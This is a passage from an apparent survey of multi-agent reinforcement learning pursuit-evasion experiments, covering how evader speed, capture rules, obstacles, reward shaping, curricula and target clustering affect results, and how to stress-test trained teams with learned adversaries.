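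Simple tag, one of the best-known pursuit tasks in multi-agent reinforcement learning, has the same imbalance. It belongs to the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), which OpenAI researchers released in 2017 along with MADDPG. By default, three pursuers with a top speed of 1.0 chase one evader with a top speed of 1.3 around two round obstacles. With each touch, the pursuers gain 10 points and the evader loses 10.

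The pursuers usually fail if the target is too fast. In *Nowhere to Go*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) set three robots to trap a fourth on floor plans of 40 to 60 square metres. Pursuers trained with MAPPO succeeded in 99.8% of games at equal speed, 80.6% when the target was 1.2 times as fast and 43.8% when it was 1.4 times as fast.

A faster evader isn't always harder to catch. In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised the evader's speed in an arena with three escape routes, and the capture rate of a MAPPO team first fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to a very fast evader having no time to change direction when a pursuer appears in its path.

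An agent's turning radius is its speed divided by its maximum rate of turn. In *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments via Path-Guided MAPPO*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) let robots turn by up to 0.6 radians in each 0.2-second step, or 3 radians per second. At 1.2 metres per second, the turning radius is 0.4 metres, half the capture radius of 0.8 metres. An evader therefore gains little from the pedestrian's tactic in the homicidal chauffeur game, which is to dodge sideways at the last moment. If the turning radius were several times the capture radius, one pursuer would keep overshooting and need a teammate to cover the other side.

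### Capture, numbers and time

A large capture radius reduces the need for coordination, because one pursuer can block a whole corridor. With a small radius, several pursuers have to close the gaps between them at the same time. In an arena without obstacles, Chen, Yu and colleagues found that the capture rates of all the baseline methods fell sharply as the radius shrank.

The definition of a capture matters as much as the radius. If a single touch ends the game, one lucky pursuer can win it alone. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the pursuers must leave the target with no move that avoids a collision, which normally takes several robots or one robot and a corner. In the Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit*, part of the MAgent2 library, a tag doesn't end the game. On a 45 by 45 grid, 25 pursuers try to tag 50 evaders for 500 steps. The pursuers are larger and much slower, and a tag does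 no damage, so the best way to score is to trap an evader and tag it repeatedly. A successful tag earns 1 point and every attempt loses 0.2, so an attempt raises the expected score only if it has more than a one in five chance of success.

Extra teammates can make cooperation less important. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested one policy with two, three and four pursuers against an evader flying at 2 metres per second. In the empty arena, all three teams caught it every time. Adding a third pursuer cut the average capture time from 130 steps to 110, but adding a fourth saved only 2 more. With three obstacles, the success rate fell from 95.0% for two pursuers to 91.5% for four, perhaps because a larger team has more ways to crash.

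Slow pursuers can catch a fast evader only because the arena has boundaries. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their trained pair of pursuers learned to corner the evader against the edge of the arena. For outdoor flights, they kept this boundary by adding a ring of artificial obstacle points to the drones' laser-scanner data.

The time limit determines whether a team must divide its work. Suppose the four sites in the running example are 8 units apart. An agent that starts in the centre has to travel about 5.7 units to the first site and 24 more to visit the others, or 29.7 in all. If it moves 0.3 units per step, it can visit all four sites alone within the 100-step limit, as long as no wall or pursuer gets in its way. At 0.15 units per step it can reach only two, so the team must split up. A tester who doubles the time limit may remove the need for coordination without noticing.

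### Sensing and collisions

Ying and colleagues' three robots detect the evader only within 2 metres, and only if no obstacle is in the way. Each robot can therefore sense at most about 13% of the 10 by 10 metre training map and about 3% of the largest, 20 by 20 metre test map, so the larger map mainly tests searching. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' arena, a drone at the centre has a sensing range of 10 metres, enough to sense every point that isn't behind an obstacle.

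Testers should also check whether teammates share what they see. In Chen, Yu and colleagues' arena, a drone with a clear line of sight shares the evader's location with the rest of the team. This prevents coordination failures in which one agent reacts to something its teammate can't see. When the evader started out of sight, their plain MAPPO team caught it in 78.3% of games, and adding a network that predicts the evader's movements raised this to 100%. But the evader followed a fixed rule, which made it predictable. A learned evader could exploit a team that relies on such predictions, for instance by setting off in one direction and doubling back behind an obstacle.

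Collision rules can largely determine the results of a pursuit test. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven training methods in a drone arena of 3.6 by 5 metres with new obstacle layouts and unfamiliar teammates. Success rates ranged from 25% to 44% and collision rates from 55% to 70%, and for every method the two add up to between 95% and 99%. Almost all the failures therefore seem to have been crashes rather than evaders surviving until time ran out, so these scores largely measure how well the drones avoid crashing. A stress test of coordination should record crashes between teammates separately from crashes into walls, because a lone agent can also hit a wall.

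### What obstacles do to a chase

An obstacle blocks movement and usually sight. Two obstacles close together create a chokepoint, a narrow passage that one agent can guard. In the running example, a pursuer that waits in the only gap in a long wall cuts off the sites on the other side, and the team needs an agent to draw it away. If the wall has a second gap, two agents can approach at once, one at each gap, and the pursuer can stop only one.

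Zhang and colleagues have a precise way to describe how much room a target has left. Write $d(x,y)$ for the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $y$ around the obstacles. With pursuers at $p_1,\dots,p_K$ moving at speed $v_p$ and a target at $e$ moving at speed $v_e$, the target's safe zone is

$$S=\left\{\,y:\ \frac{d(e,y)}{v_e}<\frac{d(p_i,y)}{v_p}\ \text{ for every pursuer } i\right\}$$

The set of points that the target can reach before any pursuer does resembles the Voronoi cell from differential games, but allows for walls and unequal speeds. A dead end may lie entirely inside this set and still be a trap, because a single pursuer can enter through its opening and shrink the set to nothing.

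The game of cops and robbers is a rough guide to when one pursuer is enough. On a tree, a graph without loops, one cop always wins. On a ring of four or more points, the robber can keep running around, so it takes two cops to catch it. A single pillar in the middle of a room turns it into a ring, while several obstacles near the walls create pockets.

*AT-Drone* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a 3.6 by 5 metre arena in which four pursuers moving at 0.3 metres per second chase evaders moving at 0.6. Capture requires coming within 0.2 metres of an evader. Typically, two of the pursuers are learners and the other two are partners they have not encountered before. The paper rates four layouts by difficulty. It rates the one with three scattered obstacles as easy and the one with a single central obstacle as slightly harder, because the evaders can move more freely. It rates five obstacles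 as hard with two evaders and hardest with three. However, it later describes the single-obstacle layout as the simplest.

### A wall in the way

Obstacles also interfere with training. Suppose the pursuer is at (0,0), its target stands still at (4,0), and a wall runs along the line $x=2$ from $y=-3$ to $y=3$. The straight-line distance is 4, but the shortest route goes around one end of the wall and is $2\sqrt{2^2+3^2}\approx 7.2$ long.

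| Pursuer's position | Straight distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0,0) | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Middle of the wall, (2,0) | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| End of the wall, (2,3) | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the evader gives the pursuer 2 points for moving up to the middle of the wall. To get around the wall from there, the pursuer has to move 3 units along it, which increases the straight-line distance from 2.0 to 3.6 and loses 1.6 points before it can gain any back. Heading directly for the end of the wall from the start also earns less at first, about 0.7 points after 2 units of travel, compared with 2 points for heading straight at the wall. An untrained pursuer will therefore probably learn to press against the wall.

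With path distance, the reward encourages going around the wall. Walking 2 units to the middle of the wall earns only 0.6, while walking 2 units towards its end earns the full 2. From the middle of the wall, every step towards either end gains reward.

Ying and colleagues use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to calculate path distance. Their shaping reward has the form

$$R_t=\lambda_{\text{pot}}\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right),\qquad \Phi(s)=-D(s)$$

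where $D(s)$ is the length of the path to the current goal and $\lambda_{\text{pot}}$ sets the size of the reward. Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, as long as $\Phi$ depends only on the state. The same is true if $D$ is the straight distance. The wall therefore leaves the best policy as it was, but makes it much harder for the learner to find.

Three pursuers trained on a fixed 10 by 10 metre map with four round obstacles, then were tested on larger maps with denser, randomly placed obstacles. The evader's top speed was 1.3 metres per second, and the pursuers' was 1.2. The table gives the share of games in which each team caught the evader.

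| Pursuers | 10 × 10 m | 15 × 15 m | 20 × 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO with path guidance | 100% | 98% | 54% |
| The same with straight-line guidance | 100% | 84% | 48% |
| Rule-based control with path guidance | 100% | 96% | 42% |
| Plain MAPPO | 100% | 60% | 42% |

On the middle map, path guidance raised success from 84% to 98%, but it changed both the reward and an arrow that each pursuer receives. The arrow points along the planned route in the guided version and through the wall in the straight-line version, and this difference may account for much of the gain. The rule-based controller reached 96% with the same planner and no learning, so most of the benefit on this map came from the planning. Every figure is an even percentage, as 50 games per entry would produce. If so, the lead of 54% over 48% on the largest map is only three games.

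The first column shows that all four teams were perfect on the training map. They differed only on the larger maps, so a tester who used only the training map would have missed the differences.

Using path distance as an adversary's reward requires a map and a new calculation whenever the target moves. Like straight-line shaping, it still favours chasing over guarding.

### Curricula for the arena

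An environment curriculum starts with an easy arena and makes it harder as the learner improves. In the wall example, the designer could start with a wall 1 unit long and extend it in stages to 6. Ying and colleagues used five stages for their pursuers. They first reduced the range at which a robot could detect the evader from 10 metres to 4, and then to 1.5. Finally, they raised the evader's speed from 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second and increased the penalties for delay and collisions.

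Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the process with DualCL, the system presented in *A Dual Curriculum Learning Framework for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Diverse Environments*. Training starts with an evader that stands still and a capture radius as large as the arena. DualCL raises the evader's speed in equal steps up to 2.4 times the drones' top speed, then shrinks the radius to slightly more than the size of a drone. The drones move to the next step when they catch the evader in at least 98% of 1,000 test games. Drones trained with MAPPO without this curriculum almost never caught the evader at the final settings.

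DualCL also chooses the obstacle layouts. It draws 70% of its training layouts from an archive of layouts the drones haven't solved yet and the rest at random. Before using a random layout, it divides the arena into squares and checks that a path connects every drone to the evader. A stress test needs a filter like this because a team's failure to reach a site behind a closed wall doesn't show poor coordination. A layout that passes the check may still be impossible to win at the given speeds.

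Chen, Yu and colleagues later used a narrower archive, which keeps layouts where the pursuers win between 50% and 90% of games and varies the starting positions but not the obstacles. Applying the same rule to an adversary's success rate would steer its training away from layouts where it always or never wins. The archive is useful for training, but a failure rate measured on layouts selected for their difficulty would overstate how often the team fails elsewhere.

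### More obstacles can make the test easier

Li, Zhou and colleagues' results show that adding obstacles can make an arena easier. The table gives the share of games in which the pursuers caught the evader, first when it was as fast as they were and then when it was twice as fast.

| Pursuers | Equal speed, no obstacles | Equal speed, nine obstacles | Evader twice as fast, no obstacles | Evader twice as fast, nine obstacles |
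|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pair | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Lone trained pursuer | 100% | 91% | 0% | 72% |
| Pair with attraction rule | 100% | 85% | 0% | 55% |
| Pair with potential-field rule | 100% | 90% | 0% | 49% |
| Pair with predictive chasing rule | 100% | 82% | 0% | 21% |

At equal speed, the obstacles made every pursuer less successful. Against the fast evader, they helped all the pursuers that had been failing. Li, Zhou and colleagues call the rise in the scripted pairs' success an artefact of obstacles trapping the evader. They also conclude that catching a faster evader requires cooperation, but their figures support this only in the empty arena. With nine obstacles, a lone pursuer caught an evader twice its speed in 72% of games, more than any of the scripted pairs did. With the obstacles, the gap between the trained pair and the lone pursuer, which is the part of the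 score that depends on having a teammate, shrank from 100 percentage points to 23.

The 2026 result has a precedent in DualCL's tests, where three scripted pursuit methods caught the evader in 1% to 4% of games with one central tower and in 46% to 56% with three towers. The extra towers may have helped partly by reducing the open space. Each tower has a third of the arena's radius, so one covers a ninth of the floor and three cover a third. Lack of space can't explain Li, Zhou and colleagues' result, since their nine obstacles together cover less than 1% of the floor.

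Li, Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small drone arena, where teams trained with one obstacle generally captured more evaders in new layouts with three. The score for their method, HOLA, rose from about 73% to 85%. They attribute the general improvement to better opportunities for cornering. They also treat HOLA's results in the new layouts as evidence that it generalises well, but a higher score is weak evidence of that if the new layouts are easier.

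The arrangement of obstacles can matter as much as their number. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested pursuers among four or five thin cylinders. Three scripted methods caught the evader in about 1% of games when the cylinders formed a wall, and in 21% to 25% when the cylinders left a narrow gap.

The effect of obstacles also depends on the learner's partners. AT-Drone's learners had collision rates of 19–31% with one obstacle when they flew with partners that greedily chased the nearest evader. With five obstacles, the rates rose to 50–60%. When the partners had learned through self-play with PPO, the rates fell from 32–43% with one obstacle to 25–34% with five. That fall is small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign of the steep rise seen with greedy partners.

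### Which of these arenas contain a learned adversary

The evader in most of these experiments follows a script. A potential-field script, for example, adds up simulated repulsive forces from pursuers, obstacles and boundaries, then moves the evader in the resulting direction. The forces from a pursuer on one side and a wall on the other can cancel out, leaving the evader stuck. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave their evader an extra rule for following walls, which should reduce this problem, but it evidently still got trapped. A learned evader could learn to avoid corners and hide behind pillars. Clutter might then help the pursuers less, or not at all, but none of the experiments on clutter included such an evader.

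| Arena | Pursuers and evaders | Speed of pursuer and evader | Control of the evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE simple tag | 3 and 1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | Left to the user, can learn |
| Farama Foundation, MAgent2 | 25 and 50 | Pursuers much slower | Left to the user, can learn |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 1 | Evader 1.0 to 1.4 times as fast | Can learn |
| Li and colleagues, AT-Drone | 4 and 2 or 3 | 0.3 and 0.6 m/s | Not specified |
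| Ying and colleagues, path-guided MAPPO | 3 and 1 | 1.2 and 1.3 m/s | Not specified |
| Li and colleagues, HOLA | 3 and 2 in training | 0.3 and 0.6 m/s | Scripted |
| Li and colleagues, 9-metre arena | 2 to 4 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.8 to 2.0 m/s | Scripted |
| Chen and colleagues, DualCL | Several and 1 | 1.0 and 2.4 | Scripted |
| Chen and colleagues, line-of-sight arena | 3 and 1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | Scripted |

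The arenas with scripted evaders measure how well the trained pursuers catch an evader that follows a particular script, so none of them is a stress test with a learned adversary. A tester could turn one into such a test with few changes, by freezing the trained pursuers, replacing the script with a policy network and training that network with PPO to escape.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

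The tester should keep the team's own speed, turning, sensing, communication and number of agents as they were in training. If a frozen team's sensing range is halved, the team may fail because its observations are unfamiliar, and this would look like a coordination failure. The time limit, capture radius and collision rules should also stay the same, because changing any of them changes the team's task.

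The adversary's speed is the most useful thing to vary, starting from the speed at which a lone agent begins to fail, followed by obstacle layout. When comparing layouts, the tester should keep the number of obstacles and the free floor area constant, so that a change in the score reflects the arrangement. Starting positions should vary in every condition. The effect of map size is hard to isolate because map size also changes how much of the arena each agent can see and how far it must travel in the time available. Results from varying it should be reported separately.

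In the running example, a reasonable first experiment would set the pursuer's speed to 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 times that of the agents and use three layouts with the same total length of wall. One layout could have a long wall with a single gap, another the same wall with two gaps, and the third short pieces scattered across the arena. Each of the nine conditions needs its own adversary, because the best response in one layout may be a poor one in another. Each also needs two reference scores against its adversary, one for a lone agent and one for four agents that ignore each other. If the four agents that ignore each other visit as many sites as the team, the tester should drop or redesign that condition.

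## Targets in clusters

Most of the arenas described so far contain one evader, so their pursuers never have to choose which target to chase. With several targets, the spacing between them matters as much as their number. A lone pursuer may take a long time to find six widely spaced targets. If the six are in a tight group, it might catch them all within seconds, or they might scatter before it catches any.

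The term "cluster target" has no settled definition, and people use it and similar terms for at least three things. It can describe the layout, when a designer places targets in groups or the targets gather by themselves, as a flock does. It can describe a pursuer's aim, when the pursuer treats several targets as one object and heads for their centre or densest part. It can also refer to a calculation that sorts targets into groups to assign them to pursuers. Each can occur without the others. For example, a pursuer can head for the average position of targets spread evenly over the arena, and some clustering algorithms return groups where none exist.

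### How to compute clusters

Suppose six targets stand on a line at $x=-1$, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11. The k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of groups and a guess at their centres. It assigns each target to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its targets, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Each step lowers the sum of squared distances

$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

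or leaves it the same, where $x_i$ are the targets and $c_k$ the centres. With two groups, the centres settle at 0 and 10.

A single outlier can spoil this. With a seventh target at $x=40$, k-means can converge to two different results, depending on the initial guess. In one, the centres are 0 and 17.5, because the outlier pulls the second centre away from the rest of its group. In the other, the outlier has its own centre and the other six targets share one at $x=5$, where there are no targets. The second result has the lower sum of squares, 154 against 679, so running the algorithm many times and keeping the result with the lowest sum would merge the two real groups.

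A Gaussian mixture model describes the targets as a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, which is its share of the targets. A target can belong partly to several clouds, with a probability for each. A pursuer can use the spread to judge how close the targets are likely to be to the centre. For example, a single cloud fitted to the original six targets has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of about 5, so the targets may not be near the centre. A straggler either widens the nearest cloud or has a cloud to itself.

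Density-based clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the user sets a radius and a minimum count. A target is a core point if at least that many targets, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other targets within the radius of a core point. The remaining targets count as noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of three, DBSCAN finds both groups and marks the target at 40 as noise.

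All three methods work on a snapshot, so they must recalculate moving groups at every step. Group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 may become group 2 at the next step unless the calculation starts from the previous centres. If a flock splits, k-means with a fixed number of groups may miss it. DBSCAN detects the split once the gap is wider than its radius, but it also merges flocks that are only crossing paths. Adding each target's velocity to the data helps DBSCAN distinguish those flocks.

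### The centroid trap

The average position of the original six targets is $x=5$. A pursuer with a capture radius of 1 catches none of them there, because the nearest target is 4 units away, whereas it would catch three at $x=0$ or $x=10$. Heading for the densest cluster avoids this problem, but two pursuers that both do so may choose the same cluster.

PPO should train a pursuer out of this mistake, since standing at $x=5$ earns no captures. It can't do so if the tester lets the pursuer observe only the targets' average position, because six targets at $x=5$ and two groups of three at 0 and 10 then look identical but require different moves.

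The trap can also be part of the scoring. *Toward multi-target self-organizing pursuit in a partially observable Markov game* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier pursuit task that counts a "mass capture" when the centre of the pursuers matches the centre of the targets. Under that rule, pursuers gathered at $x=5$ would capture all six targets without approaching any of them.

The midpoint can still be a good place for a pursuer that guards sites instead of chasing agents, like the one that hovers between the two northern sites in the running example.

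### What a cluster demands of each side

When a team is being chased, staying close together protects each agent more than it protects the team. If a pursuer picks one of $n$ nearby agents at random, each has a $1/n$ chance of being the target, an effect biologists call dilution of risk. But the pursuer still chases one of them, and once it catches that agent, the others are nearby. A cooperative team shares one reward, so it gains nothing if the same number of losses falls on different members.

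Four agents that move as a group in the 10 by 10 arena can visit only one site at a time, so they must split at some point and coordinate when they do it. The pursuer can follow only one pair if two pairs break away in different directions at the same moment. But an agent that breaks away alone while the others delay becomes an easy target, and the other three may still be too slow to cover the remaining sites.

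A pursuing team has to avoid sending everyone after the same target. Clusters make this harder because the same cluster may be nearest to every pursuer. With clusters at $x=0$ and $x=10$, three pursuers that start near $x=4$ and chase the nearest target will all go left, and the cluster at $x=10$ escapes.

### Flocks that form under pursuit

Several studies have trained prey to survive and then checked whether they form groups. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019), the prey learned with an off-policy method, either DQN, which chooses among a few fixed turning angles, or DDPG, which can choose any angle. A scripted predator picked a random target from the prey near it, chased that target for a while and then chose again. It moved at the same speed as the prey apart from occasional bursts, and it couldn't turn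 as sharply.

Hahn and colleagues trained one of ten prey at a time and copied its policy to the others after each episode. The prey in training earned 1 for every step it survived and lost 1,000 when the predator reached it. The reward did not depend on other prey, yet the prey formed flocks. These flocks resembled those in Boids, a program Craig Reynolds published in 1987, in which each agent steers towards its neighbours, matches their heading and avoids crowding them. The researchers used DBSCAN to identify the flocks before measuring them, because two flocks heading in opposite directions would otherwise look like one disordered crowd.

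A simple rule, "turn away from the predator and keep going", kept both the individual and the whole population alive longer than flocking did. Hahn and colleagues suggest that flocking is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. A prey that leaves while the others stay together is more likely to become the target, even though all of them would do better if they all scattered. They didn't test this directly, for instance by placing one turn-away prey among flocking ones and timing its survival. The turn-away rule benefits from an arena that wraps round at the edges, like the world in which Haynes and Sen's straight-line prey escaped every predator. In a walled arena, prey that always turned away would soon end up in a corner.

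Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with PPO in *Aquarium*. Six prey faced one scripted predator, which at every step chose a random target from the prey in its view. The predator averaged about five captures per 3,000-step episode when each prey learned its own policy, and fewer than one when the prey followed the turn-away rule. Prey that shared a policy did better than those that learned separately, but still worse than the rule. Kölle and colleagues mention a follow-up by Hahn's group which found that swarming can be an inferior equilibrium. Their own result has a simpler explanation. The separately trained prey often swam towards the predator, which suggests that they had not learned very well. The prey with a shared policy all swam in the same direction, which resembles one element of flocking, but the study did not measure flocking, so this is weak evidence that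 PPO produces it.

*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) trained the predators as well as the prey. Three predators and ten prey learned together for 2,000 episodes with a modified version of MADDPG. The predators shared one policy and the prey shared another, and each agent's critic received only what that agent could see. On contact, the predator received a reward of 1 and the prey a penalty of 1, and the caught prey stayed in the game. Both sides received a small penalty for moving. In the main experiments, the arena was a 2 by 2 metre square with wrap-around edges.

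Li and colleagues measured the distance from each prey to its nearest neighbour as a share of the largest possible distance in the arena. This distance fell from 22% to about 19% during training. Alignment between neighbours rose from 0.65 to 0.82, on a scale where random headings give 0.64 and identical headings give 1. Prey trained without predators showed no change in either measure. Trained prey stayed aligned after the researchers removed the predators, so they weren't merely fleeing in the same direction.

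The prey formed groups only if they could see far enough. When Li and colleagues cut the range of vision to a third of the arena's size, alignment reached only 0.75 and the distance between neighbours was about 20.5%. In separate runs with walls, the predators were scripted to head straight for the nearest prey. The prey swam in circles if they lost reward for touching a wall, and gathered along the edges if they didn't.

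### Confusion and the edge of the group

In biology, the confusion effect is a predator's difficulty in singling out one animal from a group of similar ones. Marginal predation is the tendency of predators to catch animals at the edge of a group. Both would matter in a stress test, because a team might survive by confusing its pursuer or lose because the pursuer picks off stragglers.

Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, modeled confusion by making the predator always chase the prey that had entered its view most recently. A prey could therefore escape by leading the predator past others. The prey learned with PPO to find food and avoid the predator and the walls, and their top speed was 20% lower than the predator's. The researchers measured confusion by the number of prey in the predator's memory, which was higher with 60 prey than with 15. In most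 tests, captures did not fall as the number of prey in memory rose.

From this, Ivanov and Palamas conclude that grouping prolongs each individual's life without reducing the predator's overall success. But the average prey can't live longer if the predator catches prey at the same rate. New prey replace those caught, so the population stays constant and the average lifespan equals the number of prey divided by the number of captures per step. With 60 prey and one capture every 10 steps, the average is 600 steps however the prey arrange themselves. Prey inside a group can live longer only if those outside it die sooner, which fits the observation that the predator most often caught prey that had broken away. The effect of vision is less clear, because Ivanov and Palamas attribute near-perfect grouping to prey with a limited view in their results, but to prey that could always see the predator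 in their conclusions.

Hahn and colleagues also tracked the density around each prey over the last 100 steps of its life and found that prey became isolated before the predator caught them. As the predator approached, the flock moved off and left a few members behind, and this smaller group shrank until one prey was alone.

The predators that Li and colleagues trained often caused this isolation themselves by driving into the middle of a flock and scattering it, then went after isolated prey. In another scene, a predator slowed down and stalled when its target merged with a flock. The researchers interpret this unprogrammed behaviour as confusion. But they illustrate both behaviours with example scenes and don't report how often either happened. Each predator could see at most six prey at a time, so it might also have stalled because the list of visible prey kept changing.

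| Study | How the prey learned | Predator | Number of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | DQN or DDPG | One, scripted | 10 in training, more in tests |
| Ivanov and Palamas | PPO | One, scripted | 15 and 60 |
| Kölle and colleagues | PPO | One, scripted | 6 |
| Li and colleagues | Modified MADDPG | Three, learned except in the runs with walls | 10 in training, 50 in evaluation |

None of these studies froze a trained flock and then trained a new predator against it. The three scripted predators are easily distracted by design, so the prey could survive by exploiting the script. A predator trained against the frozen flock might learn to stay with one target, or to scatter the group first. The prey also had individual rewards, unlike a cooperative team, so their flocking shows what self-interested agents do when a predator threatens each of them separately.

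### Dividing targets among pursuers

When the learners are the pursuers, clustering can help them decide who chases whom. Sun and colleagues developed a method called FSC2 for pursuers that can't communicate and see only an 11 by 11 square around themselves. Four pursuers must surround a target to capture it. Each pursuer works out how strongly it and its visible teammates belong to each visible target, using fuzzy clustering, which allows partial membership. With the settings in the study, the membership of pursuer $i$ in the group around target $j$ is

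$$\mu_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}^{-4}}{\sum_k d_{ik}^{-4}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of grid steps between them. A pursuer 2 steps from one target and 3 from another has memberships of about 84% and 16%. It then draws its target at random with those probabilities, so it usually picks the nearer one but not always. Hard clustering would always send it to the nearer one.

The method uses reinforcement learning only for the policy that searches for targets, which is trained with an actor-critic algorithm. A hand-designed planner moves the pursuers into position and prevents collisions. Sun and colleagues compared the method with several variants and with pursuers that learned the whole task. Each test consisted of 100 runs of up to 500 steps, with 16 pursuers and four targets on a 40 by 40 grid.

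| Pursuers | Targets captured | Average steps | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy clustering | 100% | 108 | 0 |
| Hard clustering | 100% | 119 | 0 |
| Fuzzy clustering without memory | 97.5% | 156 | 0 |
| Random groups without memory | 96.5% | 179 | 0 |
| Actor-critic for the whole task | 91.0% | 282 | 6.6 |
| MAPPO for the whole task | 64.8% | 479 | 12.5 |
| Independent PPO for the whole task | 45.2% | 496 | 31.1 |

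FSC2 clearly beats the PPO-based teams, but clustering doesn't seem to be the main reason. The difference between fuzzy and hard clustering was not statistically significant here or with larger teams. The random version also lacked memory of which targets the team had already captured, so it should be compared with the fuzzy version that lacked it too. Those two differ by one percentage point and 23 steps, while individual runs varied in length by more than 130 steps. Replacing the learned search with simple flocking rules did more harm, cutting captures to 88.5%. The planner's built-in protection against collisions must also explain part of the lead over PPO.

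Demir and Ure (2022), in *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, used clustering to control 50 or 100 simulated drones against a hostile swarm of 50. They trained the controller with TD3, an off-policy successor to DDPG. Its input represents each swarm as three Gaussian clouds, so the input size doesn't depend on the number of drones. At each decision, the controller chooses how many groups to form, up to five, and k-means assigns the drones to them.

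The reward determined whether the controlled swarm split. When the hostile drones arrived in two waves and the controller earned reward only for eliminating them, it divided its drones into three groups and sent two of them past the first wave to meet the second. When it also earned a bonus for outnumbering its opponents, it kept its drones together and dealt with the waves one at a time. Both strategies eliminated every hostile drone in the example runs, so neither was a coordination failure.

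The summary includes the centre and spread of each cloud but not its weight, so the controller can't tell whether a cloud stands for four drones or 40. A learned opponent could exploit this by sending a few drones as a decoy group. Demir and Ure acknowledge that the method still needs tests against an intelligent enemy.

### Herding two swarms at once

In herding, a team surrounds a group and steers it to a chosen place. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, trained defenders to herd attackers away from a protected area. A policy trained with DDPG adjusts the position, direction, size and opening of an arc of defenders, which eventually closes into a ring. The attackers are 25% faster than the defenders and follow a script that draws them towards the protected area and away from the defenders. The attackers did not learn, but the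 researchers varied the script's settings during training to expose the defenders to different behaviour.

The policy was trained with eight defenders and three attackers. With some adjustments for scale, it succeeded in 97 to 99 of 100 trials at each of four larger sizes, up to 50 defenders and 20 attackers. In the remaining failures, the outermost attacker could end up just outside the closed ring and escape. In the predator studies, such stragglers were the most likely to die.

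The ring also shows why two groups are harder to handle than one. Attackers can't pass between neighbouring defenders that are less than 3 metres apart, so eight defenders can enclose a circle with a radius of about 3.6 metres. If the six targets from the earlier example were attackers and one unit were 1 metre, a ring around their shared centre would need a radius of 6 metres and at least 13 defenders. Two small rings would use the team better, but somebody has to decide to split it.

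Wang and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, two sub-swarms approached from different directions at the same time. The researchers divided the defenders into two subgroups according to the attackers' positions, and each subgroup applied the learned policy. In the second, another sub-swarm appeared after the defenders had surrounded the first. The defenders opened their ring by a fixed angle, guided the first sub-swarm towards the second and closed the ring around both. The defenders succeeded in both example runs, but the researchers report no success rate for either case. The decisions to split and merge, which are the hardest part of the coordination, came from added rules, not the trained policy.

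A learned attacker might do much more damage. The defenders' policy receives only the attacking swarm's centre, its average velocity and the distance from the centre to the farthest attacker. If nine attackers stay together and a tenth moves 10 metres away, the centre shifts by 1 metre, but the distance to the farthest attacker grows to 9 metres. The defenders might then stretch their formation to enclose mostly empty space. Freezing the defenders' policy and training the attackers with PPO would show whether this works.

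### What else changes when targets move closer together

Clustering the targets can make a task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to coordination. If the designer of the running example moves the four corner sites into two pairs, with 1 unit between the sites in each pair and 8 units between the pairs, a lone agent's trip shrinks from 29.7 units to about 14. Even the slower agent, at 0.15 units per step, can then reach all four in time, so the team might score higher because it no longer needs to divide the work. The pursuer can also guard two sites from one spot, which pushes the score down. The designer can't distinguish these effects from a change in how well the agents work together by looking at the score alone.

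The average distance between nearest neighbours depends on the number of targets as well as on how clustered they are. In the square arena that Li and colleagues used, ten prey placed at random would have an average nearest-neighbour distance of about 22% of the maximum, which matches the figure before training. Fifty prey placed at random would average about 10%, so even without flocking they would look more tightly grouped than the ten trained prey, which averaged 19%. A fair measure compares each group with the same number of agents placed at random.

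Crowding also slows pursuit. With the same ratio of pursuers to targets, Sun and colleagues' pursuers took an average of 108 steps when there were 16 of them and 286 when there were 512. In the larger test, pursuers and targets filled 40% of the grid, and those already locked in a capture became obstacles for the rest. To isolate the effect of clustering, a tester should therefore keep the number of targets and the arena size fixed and change only the spacing. The lone-agent score for each layout then shows how much of the difference comes from shorter trips. Clusters may also be unfamiliar to a frozen team, so the tester should first check how the team handles them without an adversary.

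## Experiments with trained opponents

Several experiments have trained a new opponent against fixed policies, which the flocking and herding studies did not do. Most follow a 2019 design that used games with no chase and no teams.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues used simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. They froze the robots' policies and trained a PPO adversary against each one for less than 3% as many steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. The other two games are sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants", in which a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.

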